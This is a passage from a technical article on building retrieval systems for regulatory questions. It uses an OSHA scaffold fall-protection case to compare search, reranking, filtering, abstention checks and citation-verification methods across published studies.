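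*BifrostRAG* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar benefit from links when answering questions about OSHA's construction rules. It includes 93 questions that each need several provisions of part 1926. One is whether a warning line combined with a personal fall arrest system is acceptable for all leading-edge work, meaning work at the advancing edge of an unfinished floor or roof. The answer takes four steps. The leading-edge rule in 501(b)(2)(i) does not include warning lines in its list of equipment. It refers to 502(k), which allows alternative plans but not warning lines. Paragraph 501(b)(10) allows the combination, but only for roofing work on low-slope roofs, and 501(b)(12), on precast concrete, does not allow it. The first clause does not refer to the last two, so a reader can connect them only by their shared vocabulary.

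One system combines vector search with a graph of the documents' structure and cross-references and a graph of the concepts that provisions share. It reached 85.5% recall and 92.8% precision, compared with 69.5% and 91.1% for OpenAI's standard vector search. Neo4j's general-purpose graph system did worse than vector search, with 50.8% recall. In this comparison, graph links helped only when they represented how the regulation is organized.

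Missed cross-references limit the method. *From Regulation to Requirements* (2026) describes a program that extracted cross-references from the GDPR and the EU AI Act with almost no false ones, but it missed 36 in the GDPR (about 16%) and 44 in the AI Act (about 13%). For example, it overlooked "paragraphs 1 and 2" in Article 14(3) of the GDPR because the phrase names no article. Exceptions often use internal references of this kind.

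Designers must also decide how far to follow references between clauses. *DeepSpecs* (2025), a system for the technical specifications of 5G mobile networks, follows references recursively and then ranks everything it has collected by similarity to the question. The ranking keeps the list short, but a clause that the system could find only through a reference is likely to rank low on similarity again and be lost. Lost clauses are hard to recover later. *CA-RAG* (2026), a study of long compliance documents, found that instructions given at the writing stage could not reliably recover clauses for which the search had returned no evidence.

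### Reranking the candidates

An encoder turns the question and the clause into vectors separately, so it cannot compare their details. A reranker reads both texts together and scores the pair. It may give a low score to a clause about "insulated lines" when the question is about uninsulated ones. Because it must run once for each pair, systems apply it only to the few dozen candidates that the earlier steps returned.

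Reranking has produced small gains on regulations. It raised average recall on RegOps-Bench from 55.9% to 57.9%. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Reliable Interpretation of Radio Regulations*, El Kassimi, Fourati and Alouini (2025) found that reranking raised the share of correct answers by about one percentage point but required about 1.5 times the computing time, so they left it switched off.

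Yang, Bian and Tang (2026) got better results in *RegGuard* with a reranker trained for its own collection. They built an assistant for the drug company Roche and had GPT-4 write questions from the company's compliance files. They trained the reranker on 568 questions, each with one correct passage and several wrong ones from other files or unrelated parts of the same file. They measured faithfulness, the share of statements in an answer that the retrieved passages support. With ordinary text splitting and no reranker, faithfulness fell from 0.890 to 0.852 as the number of passages rose from 3 to 15. With the reranker, it rose from 0.897 to 0.916. The median response time was about 110 milliseconds with 3 candidates and 421 with 15, most of it spent on reranking.

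So a trained reranker seems to let a system use longer lists safely, though two details weaken the evidence. First, without the reranker, the share of questions whose source file was among the retrieved files fell from 69% to 60% as the list grew from 3 to 15 passages. A longer list should contain at least as many of the source files as a shorter one, so something is wrong with that measurement. Second, the training data labels one passage per question as correct and the rest as wrong, so the reranker could learn to rank an exception elsewhere in the same file low.

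Ju and Lee reduce this danger by reranking with three versions of the question: the original wording, only the topic and conditions that a language model has extracted (such as the actor, the timing and the amount), and the two combined. For the crew, the extracted version might read "fall protection; employees on a scaffold; 8 feet", which is closer to the exception's wording than a long question about guardrails and nets. Each clause is then scored as 1/(60 + r), where r is its best position in any of the three rankings, whereas reciprocal rank fusion would sum its scores from all three.

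Suppose the exception comes first in one ranking and fortieth in the other two, while a vaguely related clause comes tenth in all three. Adding the scores gives the exception 0.036 and the vague clause 0.043. Taking each clause's best score instead gives them 0.0164 and 0.0143, so the exception moves ahead. In Ju and Lee's test, taking the best score raised recall at the third level from 36.2% to 44.0% but lowered it by about half a point to one point at each of the other levels. The third level has only 45 questions, so the advantage is plausible but uncertain.

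After reranking, 501(b)(1) will probably still rank near the top of the crew's list. It should at this stage, because it closely resembles the question and nothing in its own text rules it out. The exception will rank higher if the reranker also reads the stored lead-in, which states that section 501 sets out where fall protection is required "except as follows".

### What distractors do to citations

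Ju and Lee tested how wrong clauses in the list affect citations. They gave the same 35-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.6, three kinds of list and let it write freely and add citations, as ordinary RAG systems do.

| Clauses given to the model | Citation precision | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct clauses | 100% | 82.9 |
| The correct clauses plus related wrong ones, ten in all | 82.3% | 70.3 |
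| Ten clauses from a real search | 52.3% | 46.7 |

The 100% is nearly automatic, since a model given only correct clauses has no wrong ones to cite. F1 is lower because the model did not cite all the clauses it was given. The next condition added wrong clauses that were one link away from correct ones, as 501(b)(1) is from the scaffold exception, and this made almost one in six citations wrong.

The fall from 82.3% to 52.3% has two causes. Real search results contain distractors, and they also lack some governing clauses. A model that never receives the right clause may cite the nearest substitute, and the search retrieved every governing article for only 39.0% of the questions. The experiment cannot show how much of the fall comes from missed clauses, so filtering alone may not close the gap. A stronger model did not close it either. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a leading model when the study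 was done, reached 52.6% with ordinary generation and real search results.

Even a perfect search that always returned ten clauses would also give the model more irrelevant clauses than governing ones, because the questions have between three and four governing references on average.

At least for an older model, answers are more accurate when the prompt contains selected passages instead of complete documents. El Kassimi and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions about the International Telecommunication Union's Radio Regulations, which govern the use of radio frequencies. It answered 59.0% correctly from memory, 59.6% with the complete documents in its prompt, and 70.9% with only the retrieved passages. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models handle long documents better, so the gap may now be smaller.

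The questions in that study were rough. A language model wrote each one from a single passage, another model judged them, and people removed only the obviously illogical ones. In one published example, the question is which frequency band a resolution identifies for high-altitude platforms. The passage gives 25.25–27.0 GHz for one direction and 27.0–27.5 GHz for the other. The answer key accepts only 27.0–27.5 GHz, although another option, 25.25–27.5 GHz, covers both. The researchers also reported 97% retrieval accuracy, but they counted a search as successful if its text overlapped sufficiently with the source passage, so the retrieved text may not have included the words needed to answer the question.

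### Comparing the filters

A system can cut distractors by several tests, and each has its own way of losing a clause that governs.

| Filter | What it should remove for the crew | How it can remove a governing clause |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | California's railing rule, if the site is in another state | The system guesses the wrong place, or the question names none |
| Date | Superseded text of 451(g)(1) | A transitional clause keeps an older rule in force |
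| Rank of authority | The eTool's loose "at a 10 foot height" | The rule or its explanation exists only in a lower-ranking document |
| Relevance score | Clauses on planking and access | An exception resembles the question only weakly |
| Model's judgment | 501(b)(1), once the model has read the exception | The model misreads the exception or the facts |
| Abstention | An answer for which the clauses are insufficient | The model refuses although it has what it needs |

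Jurisdiction is the safest filter because it relies on a stored field rather than text similarity. The *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025) tags its documents by state and program, so a pharmacist asking about New York Medicaid, the US health program for people with low incomes, never sees Ohio law. However, the system must first identify which jurisdiction the question concerns, and this step can fail. Ford and colleagues match country names by rule and use a language model to recognize forms such as "Chinese regulations". If an EU member state has no documents in the collection, their system searches EU law. They turn the filter off for comparisons between countries. In their test of 50 questions, detection failed once, and the system retrieved no clauses for that question.

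A clause in the current code may not apply to current cases, so the system also has to check which dates it covers. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested a statutory research tool, STARA, on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance in the 50 US states. Asked how Michigan calculates weekly benefits, STARA cited a method that applies only to benefit years beginning before October 1, 2000. The clause was still in the code as a historical rule, so a filter that kept current text would have kept it. Such a filter can also drop an old clause that still applies, because a new rule may leave older cases under the old one. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) tested retrieval on a Korean statute amended in 2016, 2018 and 2021. A search that followed links between the versions in force found both required provisions for each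 of 12 years. Searching by date alone found half of what was needed, and following links among current versions found a quarter. One statute with two provisions is a small test, but it supports choosing the date first and then following the links as they stood on that date.

Ranking by authority helps when summaries and guides match a question better than the rule itself, as they often do. Ford and colleagues found that reports about regulations outranked the regulations. Their search measures distance, where lower is better, and they multiply it by 0.6 for enacted laws and by 0.8 for proposed ones. An enacted clause at distance 0.95 then scores 0.57 and moves ahead of a policy paper at 0.60. They tested the system only as a whole, so their results do not show how much this adjustment contributed.

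Ju and Lee instead multiply the score of a passage from the practitioner's manual by 0.7. With their formula, a manual passage in first place scores 0.7/61, about the same as a statute in 27th place, so it would almost never reach the top ten. This is harsher than the soft tie-break they describe, which would still let a strong manual passage through.

Filtering this strictly is risky because some rules exist only in lower-ranking documents. Afane and colleagues found that STARA, which searched only statutes, missed the regulations or policy documents through which Utah, Oregon and Nevada accept part-time work searches. In the formwork case, too, the clearest explanation of why the 6-foot rule applied was in an OSHA letter. A safer way to use rank is to require a binding clause alongside each piece of guidance and to prefer the binding wording where the two differ. The eTool could then stay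 on the crew's list, but the threshold would come from the binding clause.

### How a relevance score can remove the exception

After fusing the scores, Deußer and colleagues take the ten best passages and drop any that score below 0.7. If the score falls by more than 0.2 from one passage to the next, they drop everything after the fall. They always keep at least one passage. A short list of high-scoring passages suits questions with one clear answer. The filter also suits the RePASs score they use to grade answers, which counts how many obligations in the supplied passages the answer covers. Every irrelevant passage can therefore lower the score. They do not compare results with and without the filter.

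The filter cannot detect when the collection has no answer to a question. Fusion divides by the highest score for each question, so the passage closest in meaning always has a scaled meaning score of about 1 and a fused score of at least 0.8. If a user searched the construction rules for an answer about food hygiene, at least one passage would still pass the threshold.

For exceptions, filtering by a threshold can give worse results than not filtering. The scaled scores below are invented, but they follow the pattern that the clauses' wording suggests.

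| Clause | Meaning | Keywords | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 451(g)(1), 10-foot scaffold rule | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 501(b)(1), 6-foot rule | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 500(a)(2)(i), exception | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.63 |

The exception scores below 0.7 and follows a drop of 0.29, so either part of the filter alone would remove it. No choice of α would keep it, because both of its scaled scores are below the threshold. The model would receive a 6-foot rule and a 10-foot rule without the clause that explains which applies. It might still choose correctly, because only one of the rules mentions scaffolds, but it could not cite a clause to justify the choice.

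Keyword filters fail in the same way. STARA can run one before a language model reads the provisions, to save computing time. In the unemployment-insurance test, STARA missed 69 provisions, 24 of them on two questions: whether states accept a search for part-time work, and whether they cover more nonprofit organizations than federal law requires. States phrase these rules in many ways, and Afane and colleagues concluded that the filter sometimes removed the relevant provision before it reached the model.

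The remedy is to decide separately whether a clause resembles the question and whether it limits a clause that does. The system should follow links between clauses before discarding any, because if it discards 501(b)(1) early, it also loses the path to that clause's exception. Any clause it reaches through a "limits" link should then be exempt from the relevance threshold, as should the clause being limited until a person or program has compared the two. Ju and Lee used a comparable fixed rule to build their answer key, adding the article on prior approval for questions that depend on an exception, however the question is worded. A system could similarly fetch 500(a)(2) whenever it retrieves any paragraph of section 501.

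The exemption can let in irrelevant clauses. Paragraph 500(a)(2) lists other situations besides scaffolds, and including all of them would add several distractors to a list of ten. Some later step has to judge which exceptions fit the facts.

### Letting a model judge what applies

A language model can make that judgment if it receives the clause, its lead-in, the clause it limits and the facts of the case. For the crew, it would compare "employees working on scaffolds" with the platform in the question and conclude that 501(b)(1) does not govern. The system should then move the 6-foot rule from the governing clauses to a separate list, marked as excluded by 500(a)(2)(i), so that the answer can explain why it was excluded.

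STARA works roughly by adding definitions, cross-references and parent provisions to each clause, then asking a model whether the clause meets the user's criteria. In the unemployment-insurance test, it was 83% accurate, compared with about 66% for the best ordinary RAG system that earlier researchers had tested. However, surveying all 50 states took about 3.3 hours for a single question. Asking the model about 20 candidate clauses would take far less time than asking it about an entire code.

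Models also make the mistakes that the filter is supposed to catch. STARA misclassified a Michigan provision on sharing information with the federal food-stamp program as permission to deduct food-stamp debts from unemployment benefits. A commercial tool from Westlaw made the same kind of mistake for 20 states, sometimes by citing laws on deductions for child support. These provisions share the question's vocabulary and the idea of a deduction, just as 501(b)(1) shares the idea of a height at which protection begins. A model asked whether a clause is "relevant" will accept them, so the instruction should instead ask whether the clause applies to the stated facts and which words show that it does.

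Training can make the model that writes the answer more resistant to distractors, the wrong passages retrieved along with the correct one or in place of it. Deußer and colleagues prepared 150 to 200 training examples, using their own search to supply the distractors. In 70% of the examples, the correct passage appears with three distractors in random order, and the other 30% contain four distractors and no correct passage. GPT-4o-mini wrote the target answers and was told to use only the supplied passages and to say when these were not enough to answer the question.

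Three of the five small models they tried could learn from these examples. After training, all three contradicted the supplied passages less often, and in the best case the average contradiction score fell from 0.256 to 0.134. Their answers also covered more of the obligations in the passages. When the researchers tested the trained models on Australian case law without retraining, two of the three did worse than before training. The researchers did not test whether the models cited the right clauses more often.

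The researchers chose not to train their encoder on near misses, because a passage similar to the correct one is often a second valid answer. The distractors for the writing model come from the same search over the same rules, so some of them are presumably valid too. Training the model with an exception as a distractor would teach it to ignore exceptions. Builders using this method should first have an expert or a program remove any distractor linked to the correct clause.

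### Checking that the clauses suffice

The last step before writing is to check whether the remaining clauses can support an answer. Telling the model to abstain when they can't does not work well. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, gave 12 models 300 questions with sufficient passages and 300 with insufficient ones, and instructed them to reply "unanswerable" when the answer was missing. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient passages, and refused up to 29.7% of the questions with sufficient ones. All 12 were open models of at most 32 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

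Partial evidence may be more dangerous than none. The same researchers cite an experiment by Joren and colleagues in which wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no passages to 66.1% with insufficient ones. Related passages seem to give a model enough material to answer confidently. A system answering questions about regulations is in this position when it has found 501(b)(1) but not its exception.

Chen, Hua and Xiao therefore built a separate scorer, RINSE, which scores whether the passages are sufficient before a model writes an answer. It adds up three signals: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any of them offers an answer, and whether a small language model that reads them together rates them sufficient. They tested it on pairs of cases that differ mainly in sufficiency. For example, one case might replace a needed passage with a related one. RINSE ranked the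 sufficient case higher 83.7% of the time, compared with 74.6% for the best earlier method, 78.4% for a leading commercial model asked directly, and 50% for chance. The check takes about 37 milliseconds, less time than any of the 12 models took to write a short answer.

The test questions were about general facts, such as when a film's director was born, where a missing passage is easy to notice. A missing exception is often harder to notice because the general rule reads as a complete answer. If the crew's list held only 501(b)(1), a scorer might detect that no passage mentions scaffolds. It would no longer have that clue if the list also held a few clauses on scaffold planking. *SURE-RAG* (2026) uses a definition that fits regulations better because it also counts evidence as insufficient when the passages conflict and nothing resolves the conflict. Under that definition, a 6-foot rule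 beside a 10-foot rule without the exception would be insufficient.

A program can use the links to test exceptions more strictly. For each clause that the answer will rest on, it checks that every clause limiting it is either in the list or recorded in the log with the reason it does not apply. For the crew, 451(g)(1) passes once the system has confirmed that the platform is not an aerial lift, which section 451 excludes, and that the crew is not putting up or taking down the scaffold, which (g)(2) covers. If the question leaves such a fact open, the system should ask. The test misses any exception that the links miss, so it works best alongside a scorer such as RINSE, which does not depend on them.

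Neither check can catch a clause that is wrong but looks complete. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) replaced the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one and surrounded it with four passages that held no answer. Instructions to abstain, which help when evidence is missing, did not protect small models. An outdated clause with an old threshold poses the same problem. Nothing in its text shows that a later version replaced it, so only a filter on the date fields can remove it.

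When a check finds a gap in the evidence, the system can search again before it gives up. In *S2G-RAG* (2026), a judge decides after each round whether the evidence is sufficient. On general-knowledge questions, the judge wrongly accepted 6.4% of insufficient evidence sets and wrongly rejected 31.6% of sufficient ones. That balance is reasonable for safety rules, because a needless second search takes seconds, while a premature answer may leave workers unprotected. Wrong rejections become a burden if the system refuses to answer instead of searching again. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found that models differed widely in how often they abstained despite having sufficient evidence, and a compliance officer who meets many such refusals will go back to asking a model that answers from memory.

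Many questions should get a partial answer. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tests questions for which the evidence covers only some parts, so a system should answer those parts and abstain on the rest. The crew's question is one of these if nobody has mentioned the state. The system should answer the federal part, which the clauses settle, and decline to say whether a state plan sets a lower threshold. If the crew then names California, the system has to search again with a different jurisdiction filter.

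Each time a filter removes a clause, the system should record the clause, the filter and the reason. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) treats this kind of transparency as one of three conditions for valid legal retrieval, along with recovering the structure of the law and its state at the relevant time. An auditor who doubts the crew's answer could then see that the system found the 6-foot rule and set it aside because of 500(a)(2)(i).

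## Tying each claim to a clause and checking the citation

The crew's system now has the two governing clauses, but a language model still has to write the answer. Even then, the model can attach a claim to the wrong clause, change a threshold or leave out the exception. How many of these errors a program can catch depends on the format of the answer.

### Four ways to write a cited answer

The simplest method is to let the model write freely, then have a program compare each sentence with the retrieved clauses and cite the best match. Measuring shared words is fast, but someone has to decide how much overlap counts as a match, as Qian, Fan and colleagues explain in *VeriCite* (2025). Entailment models, which judge whether one text follows from another, are more accurate but struggle with a sentence that needs several citations. The crew's "no" is such a sentence, because neither governing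 clause establishes it alone. Matching can also attach a convincing source to a wrong claim. If the model writes from memory that protection starts at 6 feet, the program will cite 501(b)(1).

With inline citation, the model adds a marker after each claim as it writes. Developers can train a model to do this, which takes many annotated examples, or put a few examples in the prompt, which works less predictably. The reader can see which claim each marker belongs to, but the model can omit a marker, garble the identifier, or put one marker after a sentence that makes two claims.

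Ju and Lee reverse the order. Their model picks a rule and then lists the claims that the rule establishes, so every claim is listed under a rule.

A model can also quote the words of the clause that settle the point. A program can check a quotation, but not a paraphrase, for an exact match with the stored text. An exact quotation can still mislead if it leaves out context. For example, the line listing "a body belt or body harness" is misleading without the sentence that bans the belt. The reader also has to work out how the quoted words apply to the case.

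The methods work well together. The model can list its claims under clause identifiers and add a quotation to each claim, and software can then turn the list into prose with inline citations.

### The scaffold answer as a record

Ju and Lee's model returns its answer in JSON, a text format of named fields that programs can read. Each field is named with a rule's identifier and holds a list of claims, except the last, which holds the answer in prose. The crew's answer might look like this in the same format, with a quotation added to each claim and an extra field for the conclusion. The identifiers use the July 2009 date from the earlier record, but a live system would use the current date.

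| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| us-cfr-29-1926.500-a-2-i@2009-07-01 | Claim: subpart L sets the fall-protection rules for work on scaffolds. Quotation: "employees working on scaffolds" |
| us-cfr-29-1926.451-g-1@2009-07-01 | Claim: the employer must protect each employee on a scaffold more than 10 feet above a lower level. Quotation: "on a scaffold more than 10 feet (3.1 m) above" |
| conclusion | No duty at 8 feet. Rests on both clauses and on these facts: the platform is a scaffold, it is not an aerial lift, and nobody is putting it up or taking it down |
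| answer | "Under the federal rules, the employer need not provide fall protection at 8 feet. A state with its own plan may set a lower threshold." |

Neither clause mentions a crew 8 feet up, so the conclusion needs its own field that lists both clauses and the facts connecting them to the case. Ju and Lee's format has no such field. Their model puts its conclusion in the prose answer, which the format does not tie to any rule, and a reader can't see which facts the conclusion assumes. If the facts are listed, a site manager can object that the platform is formwork, which would change the answer.

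The record also lacks an entry for its last sentence, about state plans. That sentence is based on OSHA's *State Plans* page, so the builder should add the page as a source and mark it as information, which ranks below a rule.

Ju and Lee use articles as field names and put the paragraph number in brackets at the start of each claim, so a check of the field names doesn't cover it. If the field names are clause identifiers, as in the table, the same check covers both the section and the paragraph. The software that runs the model can also restrict the field names to the identifiers on the retrieved list, so that the model cannot invent one.

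The format does not make the model look for exceptions, so the instructions must tell it to. For the Korean research rules, Ju and Lee told the model to search for exceptions whenever a question leaves a condition open, and to state them in the answer. In one test question, a researcher asked whether changing the budget of a project with an overseas partner needs approval, and whether a shortfall caused by exchange rates also needs it. The model listed two articles that require approval, gave each one's exception for changes due only to exchange rates, and answered both parts correctly.

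For the US health-privacy rules, they gave the model nearly the opposite instruction, telling it to cite one rule by default and mention an exception only if the cited rule contained it. This works for questions that one provision answers, but it would be dangerous for the construction rules because the scaffold exception and the 6-foot rule are in different sections.

### What listing claims under rules gains and loses

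Ju and Lee tested the format by comparing it with a version in which the model wrote free text and listed its citations on the last line. Both versions used the same search results.

| Model | Form of the answer | Citation precision | Citation recall | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion parameters | Claims listed under rules | 68.0% | 53.6% | 54.9 |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion parameters | Free text | 57.0% | 56.3% | 51.8 |
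| Qwen3.5, 4 billion parameters | Claims listed under rules | 57.1% | 46.5% | 47.0 |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion parameters | Free text | 40.0% | 51.1% | 40.2 |

The format raised precision by 11 points for the larger model and 17 for the smaller one, but lowered recall for both. The claims themselves improved less. With the larger model, the share that matched the reference answer rose from 36.1% to 43.2%.

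Besides using a different format, the free-text prompt lacked the instruction to look for exceptions, so some of the gain may come from better instructions. A list of citations on the last line is also the weakest kind of citation, since it doesn't tie each claim to a specific rule. The results therefore don't show whether the format would beat a marker after every sentence.

Ju and Lee also added the format to PIKE-RAG, a competing system with its own search method, and its citation precision rose from 56.2% to 64.3%. This suggests that the gain does not depend on Ju and Lee's own search method.

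Listing claims under rules lowered citation F1 when the prompt already contained the correct clauses. Given only those clauses, the 35-billion-parameter model had a citation F1 of 82.9 with free text and 76.0 with the listed format. In the distractor experiment, which added related but wrong clauses, the format raised precision from 82.3% to 85.2% but lowered F1 from 70.3 to 67.4. In both tests, the model left out governing clauses that were in its prompt.

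Ju and Lee accept this loss because they prioritize precision, but that is a bad tradeoff when the missing clause is an exception. A builder can recover some of the loss with a second pass. A program lists the clauses that retrieval marked as governing but that have no entry in the record, and the model must add a claim for each or give a reason for leaving it out.

A stronger model did not remove the need for this kind of structure. Gemini 3.1 Pro's citation precision rose from 52.6% with ordinary RAG to 65.7% with Ju and Lee's complete system, and its F1 rose from 46.2 to 54.6. The complete system also includes better search, so the format accounts for only part of the gain. The much smaller 35-billion-parameter model did slightly better in the same system, with 68.0% precision and an F1 of 54.9.

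### Letting software print the legal reference

The record identifies clauses by codes, but readers need a reference such as 29 CFR 1926.451(g)(1). The model could write it, but Dahl and Martínez (2026), in *Bye-bye, Bluebook?*, found that models often get this seemingly simple task wrong. The Bluebook is the standard manual of American legal citation, with more than 500 pages of rules. Dahl and Martínez gave six leading models complete and accurate details of a source and asked for the finished citation, in 914 questions based on textbook exercises and law review footnotes.

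The models produced a fully correct citation 42.6% of the time overall and 39.3% of the time for administrative law, which includes the CFR and the Federal Register. The scoring counted even a missing italic as an error, but ignoring typeface raised the administrative-law score only to about 45%. Many of these errors would still let a reader find the source, but some would not. In one case, a model invented a published location for an unpublished court decision. The study also describes a lawyer who gave a chatbot the correct title, year and link for a source, got back a citation with the wrong title and authors, and filed it in court.

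Putting the relevant Bluebook pages in the prompt raised the citation accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 42.2% to 63.1% overall. On administrative law, which covers regulations, accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 42.9%, or one more correct citation out of 42.

Dahl and Martínez then had a model pick out the parts of the citation, such as the title, section and year, and an ordinary program arrange them according to the rules. Accuracy averaged 75.0% across the six models. When given the correct parts directly, the program got every citation in the benchmark right and 98.2% of 228 new ones. Nearly all the remaining errors therefore occurred when the models picked out the parts from the question.

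In a system for regulations, each clause's record already contains the parts of its citation. The model only has to select the clause's identifier, and a program can print the reference, the edition and the effective date.

### Quoting the clause exactly

Software can check a quotation by searching for it, character by character, in the stored text of the cited clause. It should first remove differences that don't matter from both texts, such as line breaks and curly versus straight quotation marks. Dahl and Martínez did the same before comparing citations. Digits, fractions and words such as "not" must match exactly.

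The check compares the quotation with the record, so it can't detect an error in the record. If the stored text has "91⁄2 inches" where the official PDF has "9½ inches", an exact quotation repeats the error and passes.

A quotation can also be too short. "10 feet" exactly matches part of 451(g)(1), but it omits "more than", which determines whether the rule applies to a crew at exactly 10 feet. Showing the whole clause with the quoted words highlighted prevents this.

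A safer design has the model point to a passage and software copy the text. Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models describes a citations feature that does this, returning each cited passage with its position in the documents the builder supplied. Because the interface extracts the passage, the pointer always leads to real text. If the builder supplies each clause as a separate block, each citation identifies one clause. OpenAI's file search tool adds notes to the answer that name the cited file, so a builder who uploads all of part 1926 as one file learns only that the answer came from part 1926. Features like these confirm that a passage exists, but the builder still has to check whether it supports the claim and governs the case.

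The model should receive whole clauses, even if it quotes only a few words of them. VeriCite tested five models with short extracts from each passage in place of the full text, and all five cited less accurately with the extracts. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, average citation F1 across four question sets fell from 44.4 to 38.3.

### The order of the checks

A finished record should pass five checks. The easy, exact ones come first, because a clause must exist before it can support a claim.

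| Check | Who or what can do it | An error it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| The identifier resolves | A program | A citation of 451(g)(9), which does not exist |
| The quotation matches | A program | "10 feet or more" in place of "more than 10 feet" |
| The clause supports the claim | An entailment model or language model, with a person for doubtful cases | The planking rule cited for the height threshold |
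| The clause is in force and in scope | A program for the dates, a model or person for the facts | Superseded text, or 501(b)(1) applied to the crew |
| Linked exceptions have been read | A program to find them, a model or person to judge them | 501(b)(1) cited with no entry for 500(a)(2)(i) |

Only the first two checks are fully deterministic: a program always gives the same result for the same record. The date check is also deterministic, but it depends on a status field that a person filled in. Scope depends on what the platform is, as the formwork case showed, and comparing texts cannot settle that.

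If the model applies the 6-foot rule to the crew and quotes 501(b)(1) exactly, the citation passes the first three checks and the date check, and a model asked about scope may accept it too. The program that checks exceptions follows the "limits" link from 501(b)(1) to 500(a)(2)(i), finds that the record has no entry for the exception, and blocks the answer without having to judge scope.

The system checks exceptions before writing, but it needs to check them again afterward because the model may rely on a clause that the retrieval step set aside. It should run all five checks on the text after any rewriting.

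### Checking support with an entailment model

Judging whether a source supports a claim is the hardest check to automate and the one researchers have studied most. VeriCite does this while generating an answer, in three stages. A language model first writes an answer with citations, and an entailment model discards every sentence that the cited passages don't support. The language model then reads each passage alone, decides whether it helps, and writes what it can from that passage. The entailment model checks these sentences too, and software attaches the passage's number to each one that passes. Finally, the language model merges the remaining sentences into one answer and keeps the citation numbers.

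The researchers tested the entailment checks by removing them. On 948 general-knowledge questions with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, citation F1 was 77.7 with the checks and 68.9 without them. The responses contained 41.6% of the expected answers either way, so the checks made the answers easier to verify but no more correct.

VeriCite filters its sentences with an entailment model, and the benchmark it follows grades citations with the same kind of model. This gives VeriCite an advantage on that test, so readers would probably notice a gain of less than 9 points.

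On 200 of the questions, citation F1 was 80.1 with the entailment model as the checker, 73.0 when Llama 3 checked its own sentences, and 79.2 with DeepSeek-R1, a far larger language model that cost much more to run. A small specialized model therefore seems good enough for this step, at least on general-knowledge text.

Two features of VeriCite would cause trouble with regulations. First, it reads each passage alone. That suits facts that stand alone, but a model that reads only 501(b)(1) will write that the crew needs protection, and the entailment model may well approve. The researchers suspect that this stage also explains why most of their models did slightly worse than the best competing method on questions that combine several passages. Second, the final merge comes after the last check. The prompt tells the model to preserve the meaning of each sentence, but nothing verifies that it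 did, and a rewrite can easily change "more than 10 feet" to "10 feet or more".

### A separate critic

*GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one model call to draft a legal answer and a second, the critic, to check it. The drafter writes five labeled blocks (the conclusion, the rule, an explanation, the application to the facts, and the conclusion again) and must put a citation after every claim in the explanation and the application. The critic uses the same model but sees only the question, the retrieved passages and the finished draft, because the drafter's reasoning could persuade it. It splits the draft into single claims and labels each one as supported, partly supported, unsupported or miscited.

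A program, not the critic, decides whether to release the answer. It checks that the five blocks are present and in order. If they are, the system releases the draft with the critic's labels attached. If not, the drafter rewrites it using the critic's comments, and after three rounds the system marks the answer as failed.

The test had 185 questions from two existing collections of legal tasks. Six systems used the same 30-billion-parameter model and the same eight passages per question, except that one reranked a longer list itself. A model from another company judged the conclusions. Under strict accuracy, an answer counted as correct only if its conclusion was right, it had at least one citation, and every citation pointed to a retrieved passage.

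| System | Right conclusion | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, no fixed format | 57.3% | 38.4% |
| Improved search, no fixed format | 60.5% | 43.2% |
| A researcher agent and a writer agent | 58.4% | 21.6% |
| Plan, draft, review and rewrite in one conversation | 51.4% | 21.6% |
| The five-block format with a self-check list | 60.0% | 59.5% |
| GANDR | 71.9% | 70.8% |

Every system received the same instruction to cite only retrieved passages by their exact identifiers. Without a fixed format, a third of the single prompt's correct answers failed the citation check, mostly because the markers were missing or malformed. With the five-block format, almost none failed.

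The systems with several steps did worst. In one, the researcher agent passed on labels for legal doctrines that were not identifiers in the collection, and the writer cited them in correctly formatted markers. In the other, the model added subsection numbers to real identifiers, then approved the result when reviewing its own work. A simple precaution is to give the model short labels for the clauses, such as A, B and C, and have software convert them back to the full identifiers, since a model is less likely to corrupt one letter than a 30-character code.

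GANDR led the best competing system by 11.3 points, but the critic can't explain the lead. GANDR released 98.6% of its drafts in the first round, whatever the critic had found, and rewriting never turned a failed draft into a passing one. Citations don't explain the lead either, because nearly all resolved in both systems. The prompts did differ. The competing system used the drafter's prompt plus a six-line checklist to go through before answering, and the drafter did better without it. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain may come from this difference, which they did not test separately.

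GANDR's lead also shrank with other models, to 6.5 points with GLM-4.7-Flash, 3.7 with GPT-5.4 mini and 3.2 with GPT-5.4. Each of these comparisons comes from a single run. With GPT-5.4, GANDR scored 80.0% and the competing system 76.8%, a difference of six answers on 185 questions. GANDR made about 13 model calls per question to the competing system's one, and cost about three times as much. Stronger models follow citation instructions without much help, so a builder using one should expect little extra accuracy for that money.

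The results were less reassuring when the researchers asked each question five times. All five answers reached the same correct conclusion, with citations that resolved, for 46% of the questions when GANDR used the original model and 76% when it used GPT-5.4. A compliance officer who asks the same question on two days may therefore get different answers, which is another reason to store the full record of each answer.

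### How far to trust the critic's labels

To test the critic's labels, the researchers had two people with legal training label 148 claims without seeing its verdicts. The two agreed on 131 claims, which became the standard. Of the claims the critic flagged as less than fully supported, 80% had also been labeled that way by the humans (precision 0.80), and the critic flagged 88% of all the claims the humans had labeled that way (recall 0.88). Its choice among the four labels matched the human label only 45.8% of the time. Any flag is therefore a reason to check the clause, but the kind of flag is too unreliable to use.

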